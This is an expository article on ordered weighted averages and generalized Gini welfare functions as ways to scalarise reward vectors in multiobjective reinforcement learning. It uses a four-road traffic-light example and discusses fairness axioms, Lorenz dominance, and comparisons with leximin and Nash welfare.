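# Ordered weighted averages and generalized Gini welfare as ways to combine reward vectors

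## Reward vectors and weights assigned by rank

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In the textbook case the reward is one number. An agent that serves several people or pursues several objectives receives a list of numbers instead, and comparing two ways of behaving requires a rule that turns the list into a single score. The usual rule multiplies each value by a fixed weight for its objective and adds up the results. An ordered weighted average (OWA) sorts the values first and assigns the weights by position, so that one weight always goes to the lowest value, another to the second lowest, and so on. The generalized Gini welfare function (GGF) is an OWA whose weights decrease from the worst value to the best, so the largest weight falls on whichever objective is doing worst.

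### A traffic light with four roads

Suppose a traffic light controls a crossing of four roads. Every few seconds, its controller measures the queue on each road and chooses which road gets green. The standard model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (here the queues), a set of actions (which road gets green), the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a reward. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) studies fairness using the multiobjective version, in which the reward is a vector with one component per objective. The components may be different criteria, such as length, cost and duration, or the utilities of different users. In the traffic light example they are users' utilities, and the reward vector $R_t$ lists how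 many cars cleared each road during step $t$.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability and draws one at random. Running a policy through one episode, say one day, produces a return vector, the sum of the reward vectors with later steps counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} R_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1 .$$

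The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how fast later rewards lose importance. Traffic is random and the policy may be too, so $G$ differs from day to day. Its average over episodes is the expected return vector of the policy $\pi$, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$. When a task has no natural end, researchers often use the long-run average reward per step instead of the discounted sum, and the other definitions still apply.

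Suppose now that four fixed timing plans are the only policies on offer, and that their expected return vectors, in the order north, east, south, west, are

- plan A: (9, 9, 9, 1)
- plan B: (6, 6, 6, 6)
- plan C: (1, 9, 9, 9)
- plan D: (5, 6, 6, 6)

Plan B is at least as good as plan D on every road and better on one, so B Pareto-dominates D. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other available policy dominates it. A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal, since switching from any one of them to another makes the result worse on at least one road. Pareto dominance thus rules out D but does not rank the other three, so choosing among them requires another criterion. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer cite processes in which the number of Pareto-optimal policies grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

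Designers commonly use linear weights, fixing a weight $\lambda_i$ for each named objective and ranking policies by $\sum_i \lambda_i J_i(\pi)$. With equal weights of 0.25, plan B scores 6 and loses to plans A and C, which score 7, though both of them let almost nobody through on one road. A designer worried about the west road under plan A might raise its weight, using 0.1 for north, 0.2 for east, 0.3 for south and 0.4 for west. Plan A then drops to 5.8, below plan B at 6, but plan C rises to 8.2 and wins, and traffic on the north road hardly moves. The designer has to assign each linear weight to a road before knowing which road the chosen policy will serve worst.

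### Sorting before weighting

Write $v^{\uparrow}$ for the vector $v$ with its components in increasing order, so that $v^{\uparrow}_1$ is the lowest value and $v^{\uparrow}_n$ the highest. An OWA with non-negative weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that sum to one is

$$\mathrm{OWA}_w(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v^{\uparrow}_i .$$

With weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) the sorted version of plan A is (1, 9, 9, 9), and its score is 0.4 + 2.7 + 1.8 + 0.9 = 5.8. Plan C sorts to the same list and gets the same 5.8. Plan B scores 6 and wins; plan D scores 5.6. Swapping the names of the roads changes nothing. (Sorting does presuppose that the values share a scale. Cars can stand in one list with cars, but seconds of delay and litres of fuel need some conversion first.)

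Yager (1988), in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking*, introduced the operator to combine the degrees to which an option satisfies several criteria into one overall judgement. A strict "and" requires the option to satisfy all the criteria, which amounts to taking the lowest score, while an "or" requires it to satisfy at least one, which amounts to taking the highest. Most real requirements lie between these extremes, for instance that an option should meet most of the criteria, and Yager's operator can represent the whole range. *Ordered Weighted Averaging Operators 1988–2014* (Emrouznejad and Marra, 2014) restates his formula as $F(a_1, \dots, a_n) = W_1 b_1 + \dots + W_n b_n$, where $b_1$ is the largest of the values, $b_2$ is the second largest, and so on, and each weight $W_i$ is attached to a position in this ordering rather than to a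 particular criterion.

Weymark worked earlier and on a different problem, the measurement of income inequality. Economists commonly measure it with the Gini index, the average absolute gap between all pairs of incomes divided by twice the mean income. Plan A, read as a distribution over four roads, has a Gini index of 0.21, and plan B has an index of 0. The index corresponds to a welfare function that sorts incomes in ascending order and weights each by its rank counted from the top. *Exploring A New Class of Inequality Measures and Associated Value Judgements* (Creedy and Subramanian) describes this function as Borda-type, after the voting rule that awards points by rank. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) gives the weights as $w_i = (n-i+1)/n$. For four values, these are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and dividing them by their sum yields the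 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of the traffic example. When the total is fixed, maximising this weighted sum is equivalent to minimising the Gini index. *Generalized gini inequality indices* (Weymark, 1981) keeps the sorting but allows any weights under which a lower income never counts for less than a higher one.

The two traditions arrived at nearly the same formula, but Yager sorts values from best to worst and the Gini literature sorts them from worst to best. Yager's order is still in use, and *Matrix Aggregation Operators* (Gutiérrez, Urio-Larrea and colleagues, 2026) attaches the $i$-th weight to the $i$-th largest element. The formula for $\mathrm{OWA}_w$ above follows the Gini order, and from here on the first weight always belongs to the worst value. Reversing the list of weights converts one order to the other, but forgetting to do this can lead to the wrong choice. In Yager's order, the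 weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) give the most weight to the best-served road, and plan A then beats plan B by 8.2 to 6.

The familiar ways of summarising a list are all OWAs:

| Rule | Weights, worst value first | Same weights in Yager's order | Score of plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Gini weights | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | 5.8 |
| Mean | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 7 |
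| Second-lowest value | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 9 |
| Maximum | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 9 |

An OWA is a GGF when its weights decrease from the worst value to the best, but papers differ on whether the decrease must be strict. Siddique and colleagues require every weight to be positive and strictly larger than the next. Under that definition the minimum and the mean are not GGFs, but a GGF can come arbitrarily close to the minimum as $w_1$ tends to 1 and the rest to 0, or to the mean as all the weights tend to $1/n$. Do and Usunier require only that the weights never increase, so the minimum and the mean both count as GGFs. (They also fix $w_1 = 1$ where others make the weights sum to one, which changes the scale but not the ranking of policies.) The choice of definition determines whether some of the axioms hold strictly or only weakly. The maximum and the second-lowest value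 are not GGFs under either definition.

The second-lowest value is a useful warning. Researchers on OWA operators often describe a weight vector by its "orness", a number that locates it between "and" and "or"; in worst-first order it is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (i-1)\,w_i ,$$

which is 0 for the minimum, 0.5 for the mean and 1 for the maximum. The Gini weights for four values have an orness of one third. So does the rule that reads off the second-lowest value, and that rule ignores the worst-off road altogether. A low orness is a consequence of decreasing weights and no substitute for them.

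Decreasing weights bring one further property, which later arguments use repeatedly. Siddique and colleagues write the GGF without any sorting, as

$$\mathrm{GGF}_w(v) = \min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{\sigma(i)}\, v_i ,$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all the ways of handing the $n$ weights to the $n$ named objectives. The reason is an exchange argument. If a larger weight sits on a larger value and a smaller weight on a smaller value, swapping the two weights lowers the sum, so the sum is lowest when the largest weight sits on the smallest value, the next largest on the next smallest, and so on. For four roads there are 24 possible assignments, each of them an ordinary set of linear weights, and the GGF scores a policy by the least favourable of the 24. Plan A gets anything from 5.8 to 8.2 depending on the assignment, and its GGF is 5.8. A minimum of linear functions is concave and piecewise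 linear, and this makes the GGF far easier to optimise than an OWA with arbitrary weights.

### How the two lines met in sequential decisions

For some time the literature on OWA operators grew mostly within fuzzy logic and multicriteria decision-making. Emrouznejad and Marra traced 537 records from 1988 onwards and found Yager's paper at the root of the citation network. Their main line of development also includes a 2003 paper by Ogryczak and Śliwiński on linear programs with an OWA objective, whose keywords include "equity" and "lexicographic maximin". So by then some researchers using Yager's operator were working on the kind of question Weymark had studied.

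Rank weights were next applied to Markov decision processes. Ogryczak, Perny and Weng (2011) minimised ordered weighted regrets, which apply rank weights to each objective's shortfall from its best achievable value. Perny and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, cite that work and consider policies that are optimal in terms of the running totals of the sorted values. Both papers address planning, where the transition probabilities and rewards are given in advance. Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objective Bandits*, moved to learning from experience. They optimised what they call the generalized Gini index in a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs and no changing state. They left full reinforcement learning to future work, with electric battery control as the intended application.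 Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) adapted three deep reinforcement learning algorithms to the GGF, learning one policy for one weight vector. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a single network to supply a set of policies for users whose preferences are not known in advance.

### Averaging before or after the welfare function

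A policy produces a different return vector in each episode, and this leaves open a question that the definition of the GGF does not settle. One may average the return vectors over episodes and apply the welfare function once, to the average. Or one may apply it to every episode's return vector and average the scores. For a welfare function $\phi$ the two quantities are

$$\phi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]\big) \quad \text{(welfare of expected returns)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi(G)\big] \quad \text{(expected welfare)}.$$

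The welfare of expected returns and the expected welfare of returns can rank policies differently. For example, a policy with two objectives returns (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and generalized Gini welfare puts a weight of 0.7 on the worse value and 0.3 on the better. The expected return vector is (5, 5), so the welfare of expected returns is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5. But each episode has a welfare of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the expected welfare is 3. A policy that always returns (4, 4) scores 4 on both measures, so it ranks below the random policy on the welfare of expected returns and above it on expected welfare.

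With linear weights, averaging returns before or after scalarising them gives the same result, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) states this and notes that the results differ for all other functions. Averaging first gives what the field usually calls scalarised expected returns, and averaging last gives expected scalarised returns. A GGF is concave, so the welfare of expected returns is never below the expected welfare. The difference comes from inequality within episodes that cancels out across them. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers and colleagues, 2014) gives an extreme case with a different non-linear function, where one policy has one and a half times the expected return of the other on both objectives, but its scalarised return is zero in every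 episode.

The right measure depends on whether the same people go through many episodes or only one. Drivers who use the same crossing every day can reasonably let a good Tuesday make up for a bad Monday, so the welfare of expected returns suits them. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the contrasting example of a treatment plan that trades the chance of a cure against side effects. Each patient goes through only one episode, so good results for other patients don't make up for a bad one.

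Work on fairness has used both the welfare of expected returns and expected welfare. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer maximise the first, $\mathrm{GGF}_w(J(\pi))$. Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, treat each component of the reward as a separate user and maximise the second. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) considers both rules for a family of power means that runs from the minimum through the geometric mean to the ordinary mean. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against Fan and colleagues that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness, because the welfare function is non-linear, and that one must therefore optimise the welfare of expected returns. But non-linearity shows only that the two measures differ, and gives no reason to prefer either. In the coin example, it is expected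 welfare that reflects the objective left with nothing in each episode. The objection holds only if fairness is already taken to mean balance in the long-run averages, which is reasonable at a crossing but strange in a hospital. The labels in this literature are also unreliable. Siddique and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, describe Fan and colleagues as using scalarised expected returns, the opposite of the objective that Fan and colleagues set out.

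A third option is to apply the function to the reward vector at every step and add up the results. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) calls this the return of scalarised rewards and describes it as the default in single-objective reinforcement learning. With rank weights, this sum can fail to distinguish equal from unequal treatment. Suppose that each green phase lets one car through on one road and that the Gini weights apply. Every step then has a reward vector with a single 1 and three zeros, which scores 0.1 whichever road gets the 1. Over four steps, ignoring discounting, the total is 0.4 both for a light that gives each road one turn and for a light that stays green for the north road. Applying the GGF to their return vectors, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0), gives 1 and 0.4 instead.

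## What the axioms say about the worst-off objective

Suppose that a designer ranks policies by the welfare of expected returns, with three objectives and the GGF weights (4/7, 2/7, 1/7). One policy has the expected return vector (6, 5, 3) and another has (9, 5, 1). Sorting gives (3, 5, 6) and (1, 5, 9), and the scores are

$$\tfrac47\cdot 3+\tfrac27\cdot 5+\tfrac17\cdot 6=\tfrac{28}{7}=4, \qquad \tfrac47\cdot 1+\tfrac27\cdot 5+\tfrac17\cdot 9=\tfrac{23}{7}\approx 3.29 .$$

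The policy with (6, 5, 3) scores higher, although its total is 14 and the other policy's is 15. It has 2 more units on the worst-off objective and 3 fewer on the best-off one. The 2 extra units have weight 4/7 each and add 8/7 to the score, while the 3 missing units have weight 1/7 each and subtract 3/7.

### The exchange rate between ranks

If a change keeps the objectives in the same order, adding one unit at rank $i$ raises the score by $w_i$, and removing one unit at rank $j$ lowers it by $w_j$. A gain of one unit at rank $i$ therefore makes up for a loss of up to $w_i/w_j$ units at rank $j$. With the weights above, one more unit for the worst-off objective makes up for a loss of up to 4 units from the best-off one, or 2 from the middle one. For example, taking 4 from the best and giving 1 to the worst turns (9, 5, 1) into (5, 5, 2), and the score stays at 23/7.

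An objective has the largest weight only while it is the worst off. Suppose the third objective in (9, 5, 1) improves while the other two stay fixed. Each unit of improvement adds 4/7 to the weighted average until the objective reaches 5, then 2/7 until it reaches 9, and 1/7 after that.

Economists describe the same trade-off with a thought experiment called the leaky bucket, in which a judge decides how much of a dollar may be lost in moving it from a richer person to a poorer one. For rank weights, Creedy and Subramanian give the largest acceptable loss as the fraction $1-w_j/w_i$, where $j$ is the giver's rank and $i$ the receiver's. In the example that is three quarters of the dollar. For ten people under the evenly spaced weights of the Gini index, they find that the judge accepts a loss of 70 cents when the money goes from the eighth-poorest person to the poorest, but only 10 cents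 when it comes from the second-poorest. With weights built from the Fibonacci sequence, the two figures are 97 and 38 cents. Under a single weight vector, the acceptable loss can therefore be large when reward moves to the worst-off objective from a much better-off one, but small when it moves from the second-worst.

### Two equivalent forms

The permutation form scores a vector by the least favourable way of handing the weights to the named objectives. Three objectives allow six ways:

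| Weights on objectives 1, 2, 3 (in sevenths) | Score of (6, 5, 3) | Score of (9, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 37/7 | 47/7 |
| 4, 1, 2 | 35/7 | 43/7 |
| 2, 4, 1 | 35/7 | 39/7 |
| 2, 1, 4 | 29/7 | 27/7 |
| 1, 4, 2 | 32/7 | 31/7 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 28/7 | 23/7 |

The lowest entries are 28/7 and 23/7, as before. With fixed linear weights, the higher-scoring vector depends on the row, and (9, 5, 1) scores higher wherever objective 1 has a larger weight than objective 3. The GGF score is a lower bound on all six weighted sums, so a policy with a GGF score of 4 has a weighted sum of at least 4 however these three weights are assigned to the objectives.

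The other form uses the Lorenz vector, whose $k$-th component is the sum of the $k$ lowest values:

$$L_k(v)=v^{\uparrow}_1+\dots+v^{\uparrow}_k .$$

Each sorted value is the difference between two neighbouring Lorenz components, $v^{\uparrow}_k=L_k(v)-L_{k-1}(v)$ with $L_0(v)=0$. Substituting this into the definition and collecting terms gives

$$\mathrm{GGF}_w(v)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(w_k-w_{k+1})\,L_k(v), \qquad w_{n+1}=0 .$$

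*An Efficient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Fair Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Nguyen and Weng, 2018) describes this as a weighted sum of Lorenz components, which are running totals of the values from worst to best. In the example, the coefficients are (2/7, 1/7, 1/7). The Lorenz vector of (6, 5, 3) is (3, 8, 14), so its weighted sum is 6/7 + 8/7 + 14/7 = 4. The Lorenz vector of (9, 5, 1) is (1, 6, 15), so its weighted sum is 2/7 + 6/7 + 15/7 = 23/7. The worst value counts in all three components, the middle value in two, and the best value only in the last.

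When the objectives are costs, the worst-off objective is the one with the largest cost, so the running totals have to start there. *Multi-objective Bandits* uses costs but defines the Lorenz vector from the smallest component upwards, which does not fit its own formula. Its linear program adds the largest costs first and gives the right value.

### Efficiency, impartiality and transfers

Siddique et al. (2020) require a fair solution to have three properties. Efficiency means that the solution is Pareto-optimal. Impartiality means that users with the same characteristics are treated the same. For a welfare function, this means that swapping the names of the objectives doesn't change the score. Equity means that a Pigou–Dalton transfer, which moves value from a better-off objective to a worse-off one in an amount smaller than the gap between them, improves the solution. Each property puts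 a different condition on the weights.

Impartiality holds for any weights, because sorting the rewards discards which objective each one came from. It makes sense only where the objectives are comparable and equally important. The vectors (9, 5, 1) and (1, 5, 9) get the same score, so an impartial rule does not penalize a policy for always leaving the same objective last.

To prove efficiency, suppose that $v$ Pareto-dominates $u$. At least $n-k+1$ components of $u$ are greater than or equal to its $k$-th lowest value. The same components of $v$ are also at least that value, so $v^{\uparrow}_k\ge u^{\uparrow}_k$ at every rank $k$. Since $v$ has the higher total, the inequality is strict for at least one rank, so $v$ scores strictly higher if all the weights are positive. This argument does not require the weights to decrease.

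If some weights are zero, $v$ scores at least as high as $u$ but may only tie with it. With weights (2/3, 1/3, 0), the vectors (3, 5, 6) and (3, 5, 100) both score 11/3, because the best value has weight zero. An optimiser can therefore return a policy that another available policy dominates. If there are finitely many policies, at least one of the top scorers is Pareto-optimal, but finding it takes a second criterion to break the tie.

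The proof for transfers uses the fact that $L_k(v)$ is the smallest total of any group of $k$ objectives. A transfer moves an amount $\varepsilon$ from objective $j$ to objective $i$, where $v_i<v_j$ and $0<\varepsilon<v_j-v_i$. Any group that contains both objectives, or neither, keeps its total. A group with $i$ but not $j$ gains $\varepsilon$. A group with $j$ but not $i$ loses $\varepsilon$, but because $\varepsilon<v_j-v_i$, its new total is still greater than the old total of the group with $i$ in place of $j$. So no group of $k$ objectives has a new total below the old $L_k(v)$, and no Lorenz component falls.

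The transfer raises at least one component of the Lorenz vector. Let $k$ be the number of objectives whose value was no higher than $v_i$. Before the transfer, exactly one group of $k$ objectives had the smallest total, and it contained $i$ but not $j$. After the transfer, every group of that size has a total above the old minimum, so component $k$ rises. In the Lorenz form, the components before the last have coefficients $w_k-w_{k+1}$, and the last component, the total, does not change. If the weights never increase from worst to best, these coefficients are non-negative and a transfer never lowers the score. If the weights strictly decrease, the coefficients are positive and every transfer raises the score. For example, moving 3 units from the best to the worst objective turns (9, 5, 1) into (6, 5, 4). The Lorenz vector goes from (1, 6, 15) to (4, 9, 15), and the score rises from 23/7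 to 32/7.

The condition is also necessary. If a rank has a smaller weight than the next rank up, a small transfer from the higher rank to the lower one lowers the score. If the two weights are equal, the transfer leaves the score unchanged. For example, under the minimum, which has weights (1, 0, 0), a transfer of one unit turns (7, 4, 3) into (6, 5, 3), but both vectors score 3. A single zero at the end, as in (2/3, 1/3, 0), can break efficiency but preserves the transfer property, because the weights still decrease strictly.

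### Lorenz dominance

A vector $v$ Lorenz-dominates $u$ when $L(v)$ Pareto-dominates $L(u)$. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of (11, 11) and (12, 9), neither of which Pareto-dominates the other. Transferring one unit within (12, 9) gives (11, 10), and raising the 10 to 11 is a Pareto improvement. The Lorenz vectors, (11, 22) and (9, 21), reflect both steps, so (11, 11) Lorenz-dominates (12, 9).

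This is an instance of a theorem that *An Axiomatic Approach to Robustness in Search Problems with Multiple Scenarios* (2012) credits to Chong (1976). Pareto improvements and Pigou–Dalton transfers always lead to a Lorenz-dominating vector. Conversely, whenever one vector Lorenz-dominates another, some sequence of such steps leads from the dominated vector to the dominating one. Lorenz dominance is therefore the smallest transitive relation that respects both principles. (The theorem's usual statement also admits transfers of the whole gap. These only swap two values, so they leave the Lorenz vector as it was.)

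Lorenz dominance also determines when all GGFs with positive, strictly decreasing weights agree that one vector is better than another. Their coefficients in the Lorenz form are all positive, so each of them scores a Lorenz-dominating vector higher. If each vector is higher on some Lorenz component, a designer can make either one win by putting nearly all the Lorenz-form weight on a component where it is higher. This happens in the opening example, where (6, 5, 3) has Lorenz vector (3, 8, 14) and (9, 5, 1) has (1, 6, 15), so (6, 5, 3) is higher on the first two components and lower on the total. Moving from (9, 5, 1) to (6, 5, 3) changes the score by $2w_1-3w_3$, so (6, 5, 3) wins only if the worst value has more than 1.5 times the weight of the best.

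How much Lorenz dominance narrows the choice depends on the problem. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* constructs a decision process with $N$ successive choices whose deterministic policies yield the vectors $(x,\,2^N-1-x)$ for every whole number $x$ from 0 to $2^N-1$. For $N=10$, all 1,024 vectors are Pareto-optimal, but only (511, 512) and (512, 511) are Lorenz-optimal. A variant yields the vectors $(x,\,3\cdot 2^N-2x)$ for $x$ from 0 to $2^{N-1}-1$, all of which are Lorenz-optimal. For $N=10$ there are 512 of these, from (0, 3072) to (511, 2050).

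In the variant, the other objective loses two units for each unit the worse-off objective gains. The transfer principle does not apply, because it covers only transfers that preserve the total. The choice depends instead on whether $w_1/w_2$ exceeds this exchange rate of 2. A GGF selects (511, 2050) if the ratio is above 2 and (0, 3072) if it is below.

*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) defines fair policies as those that no other policy Lorenz-dominates. It presents this as an alternative to requiring absolute equality, which may be infeasible and leaves the decision-maker with a single policy. The definition gives the decision-maker a set of policies to choose from without requiring any weights. But it also counts the policy with (0, 3072) as fair, so it doesn't guarantee the worst-off objective any minimum level.

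### The Gini index as a special case

One choice of weights turns the GGF into the mean times one minus the Gini index. Write $\bar v$ for the mean of the values. In the sum of absolute gaps over all pairs, which forms the numerator of the index, the value at rank $i$ appears with a plus sign for each of the $i-1$ values below it and with a minus sign for each of the $n-i$ values above it. Its net coefficient is $2i-n-1$, so

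$$\mathrm{Gini}(v)=\frac{1}{n^2\bar v}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,v^{\uparrow}_i, \qquad \bar v\,\big(1-\mathrm{Gini}(v)\big)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2(n-i)+1}{n^2}\,v^{\uparrow}_i .$$

The weights on the right are Nguyen and Weng's weights for the classic Gini index, which are positive, strictly decrease, and sum to one. For three objectives they are (5/9, 3/9, 1/9), so the reward vector (6, 5, 3) scores 5/9 × 3 + 3/9 × 5 + 1/9 × 6 = 4. The vector's mean is 14/3 and its Gini index is 1/7, and the mean times one minus the Gini index is also 14/3 × 6/7 = 4.

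These weights differ slightly from the evenly spaced (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) of the traffic example. Creedy and Subramanian point out that the two versions diverge for small populations and agree for large ones. The evenly spaced weights give exactly

$$\bar v\left(1-\frac{n}{n+1}\,\mathrm{Gini}(v)\right),$$

which for plan A, with a mean of 7 and a Gini index of 0.214, is 7 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.214) = 5.8.

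Multiplying out $\bar v(1-\mathrm{Gini})$ gives the mean minus half the average absolute gap, so a higher mean can make up for a wider spread. Ben Porath and Gilboa (1994) derive this kind of expression from axioms in *Linear measures, the gini index, and the income-equality trade-off*. They begin with a policymaker who compares only distributions with the same total income, then extend the axioms to distributions with different totals. The ranking behind the Gini index extends to a linear combination of total income and the index.

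### What singles out weights on ranks

Many functions besides the GGF satisfy efficiency, impartiality and the transfer principle. The sum of square roots does so for non-negative values, and the sum of logarithms does so for positive ones. These three properties alone therefore don't imply that the weights must depend on rank.

Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion*, lists the axioms behind the function that Weymark proposed: anonymity (also called impartiality), the Pareto principle, the transfer principle, continuity and rank-separability. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking when values change slightly. There is also a measurement assumption that multiplying all values by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, does not change the ranking. Sakamoto credits Ebert (1988) with proving that these conditions characterise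 the generalized Gini ordering.

Rank-separability is a weaker form of full separability, the more familiar axiom that objectives with the same value under both policies must not affect the comparison. A GGF violates full separability. With the weights (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), the vector (6, 5, 3) scores 28/7 and beats (9, 5, 2), which scores 27/7. If the second objective rises from 5 to 10 in both, the order reverses, and (6, 10, 3) scores 34/7 and loses to (9, 10, 2), which scores 36/7. The second objective is still equal under both policies, but its rise moved the first objective from the top rank to the middle one and doubled its weight. Rank-separability permits this reversal because it requires only that a shared value at the same rank make no difference.

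Someone who finds the reversal unacceptable has few alternatives. According to Sakamoto, Deschamps and Gevers (1978) proved that, under the same assumption about measurement, only the plain sum and leximin satisfy anonymity, the Pareto principle, full separability and a minimal equity condition. The plain sum ignores how values are distributed. Leximin compares the worst values first and moves to the next-worst only if they tie, so any gain for the worst-off, however small, outweighs any loss to the others. The GGF can take positions between these two because it gives up full separability.

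Another derivation of the same formula shows more directly where the weights come from. In *Characterization of Some Aggregation Functions Arising from Multicriteria Decision Making Problems*, Fodor, Marichal and Roubens prove that an aggregation rule is an OWA exactly when it has four properties. Its result does not depend on which objective has which value, never falls when a value rises, equals $x$ when all the values are $x$, and is additive and scales in proportion for vectors whose components have the same order.

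Additivity does most of the work. One can build the sorted vector (3, 5, 6) from three simple pieces, all in the same order:

$$(3,5,6)=3\,(1,1,1)+2\,(0,1,1)+1\,(0,0,1).$$

If a rule is additive for such vectors, the scores of the pieces determine it. With the weights of the example, the pieces score 1, 3/7 and 1/7, so the total is again 3 + 6/7 + 1/7 = 4. Every other sorted vector is a combination of the same three pieces, so the weights determine the whole rule. Additivity fails for vectors in different orders, as it must if the rule is to reward equalising. With weights (0.7, 0.3), the vectors (10, 0) and (0, 10) score 3 each, but their sum (10, 10) scores 10 rather than 6.

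The four properties of Fodor and colleagues do not require aversion to inequality, and the maximum satisfies all of them. The weights have to decrease only when the transfer principle is added.

The measurement assumption is the most questionable part of this case for rank weights. Adding 100 to every value in the opening example gives (106, 105, 103) and (109, 105, 101), and the scores still differ by 5/7. A GGF therefore treats a gap between destitute people the same as an equal gap between rich people. Sakamoto argues that the assumption, in its traditional form, confuses a change of unit with a real change in well-being. Incomes of 100 and 500 yen are not a hundredfold improvement on incomes of 1 and 5 dollars if a dollar buys 100 yen. If a rule accounts for units, it can apply a concave function to each value before weighting by rank, so that a unit counts for more at a low level. Such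 a rule can respond to poverty as well as to relative position. This is a serious reason to consider alternatives to the GGF for a system in which an objective fails altogether below some threshold.

### The minimum, leximin and Nash welfare

Nash welfare is the product of the values. Its ranking is the same as that of the sum of logarithms, which Creedy and Subramanian treat as one member of Atkinson's family of welfare functions. Four policies, with values chosen so that the rules disagree, bring out the differences:

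| Policy | Values | Total | GGF (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (4, 4, 4) | 12 | 28/7 | 64 | **4** |
| Q | (3, 6, 9) | 18 | 33/7 | **162** | 3 |
| R | (1, 5, 20) | 26 | **34/7** | 100 | 1 |
| S | (0, 0, 30) | **30** | 30/7 | 0 | 0 |

The minimum selects P, which gives the worst-off objective more than any policy selected by the other rules in the table. This is the right criterion when the weakest part determines whether the whole works, as in a chain, and the GGF is a poor substitute in such cases. With the weights used here, the GGF selects R, whose worst value is 1, because the best-off objective's gain of 11 units over Q outweighs the losses of the other two. The minimum's weakness is that it gives (4, 4, 4) and (4, 50, 50) the same score.

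Leximin removes that defect and also selects P. It strictly satisfies efficiency, impartiality and the transfer principle. It also needs less information than the GGF because it compares only levels, not the sizes of gains and losses. However, it accepts any loss to better-off objectives, however large, in exchange for any gain to a worse-off one, however small. Nguyen and Weng object that it ranks (1, 1, …, 1) above (0, 100, …, 100), a choice they call debatable. With three objectives, the GGF with the example weights reverses this ranking, scoring the vectors at 1 and about 43. A GGF can reproduce the leximin ranking exactly over a limited range, such as whole numbers from 0 to 100 if each weight is 101 times the next.

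The best argument for Nash welfare is that it gives more weight to the worst-off objective as that objective falls further behind. For small changes, Nash welfare treats one unit for the worst-off objective as worth $v^{\uparrow}_n/v^{\uparrow}_1$ units from the best-off one. This rate is 1.01 at (101, 100.5, 100), where the worst trails the best by 1, and 101 at (101, 50, 1), where it trails by 100. The GGF rate is 4 in both cases. Anyone who thinks a large shortfall justifies more sacrifice than a slight one will find that the GGF allows too much sacrifice from the best-off objective in the near-equal case and too little in the unequal one. In the table, Nash welfare selects Q, which keeps the worst value at 3.

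Nash welfare also ranks policies the same way if one objective's units change. For example, measuring an objective in hundreds of cars rather than single cars divides every policy's product by 100. Under a GGF, the same change could alter which objective counts as the worst.

These advantages depend on positive values and a meaningful zero. All vectors containing a zero tie, so (0, 100, 100) is no better than (0, 1, 1), and two negative values multiply to a positive one. Rewards in control problems are often penalties, and the GGF handles those without adjustment because adding the same constant to every value does not change how it ranks vectors.

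### What an axiomatic argument cannot show

A characterisation theorem proves that anyone who accepts certain axioms must use a certain family of functions, but not that anyone should accept those axioms. Sakamoto notes that the choice of plausible axioms is highly contentious. For example, some readers will see the reversal between (6, 5, 3) and (9, 5, 2) as a sensible response to a changed ranking, while others will see it as a reason to reject rank weights.

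The axioms also don't determine the weights. The vector (0.335, 0.333, 0.332) is positive and strictly decreasing, so it gives a GGF with all three fairness properties. With these weights, (9, 5, 1) scores 4.99 and (6, 5, 3) scores 4.66, so the GGF selects the policy with the lower worst value. Readers who know only that a system maximises a GGF can therefore infer almost nothing about how far it protects the worst-off objective. They also need to know the ratios between the weights. Creedy and Subramanian call such weights value judgements and suggest stating them as tolerated leaks, so that readers can compare them with their own views and perhaps conclude that none of the available measures fits.

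The proofs also concern exact scores and exact maximisers. If training stops short of the maximum, another available policy may Pareto-dominate the one it returns, even when every weight is positive.

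## Choosing the weights and putting objectives on a common scale

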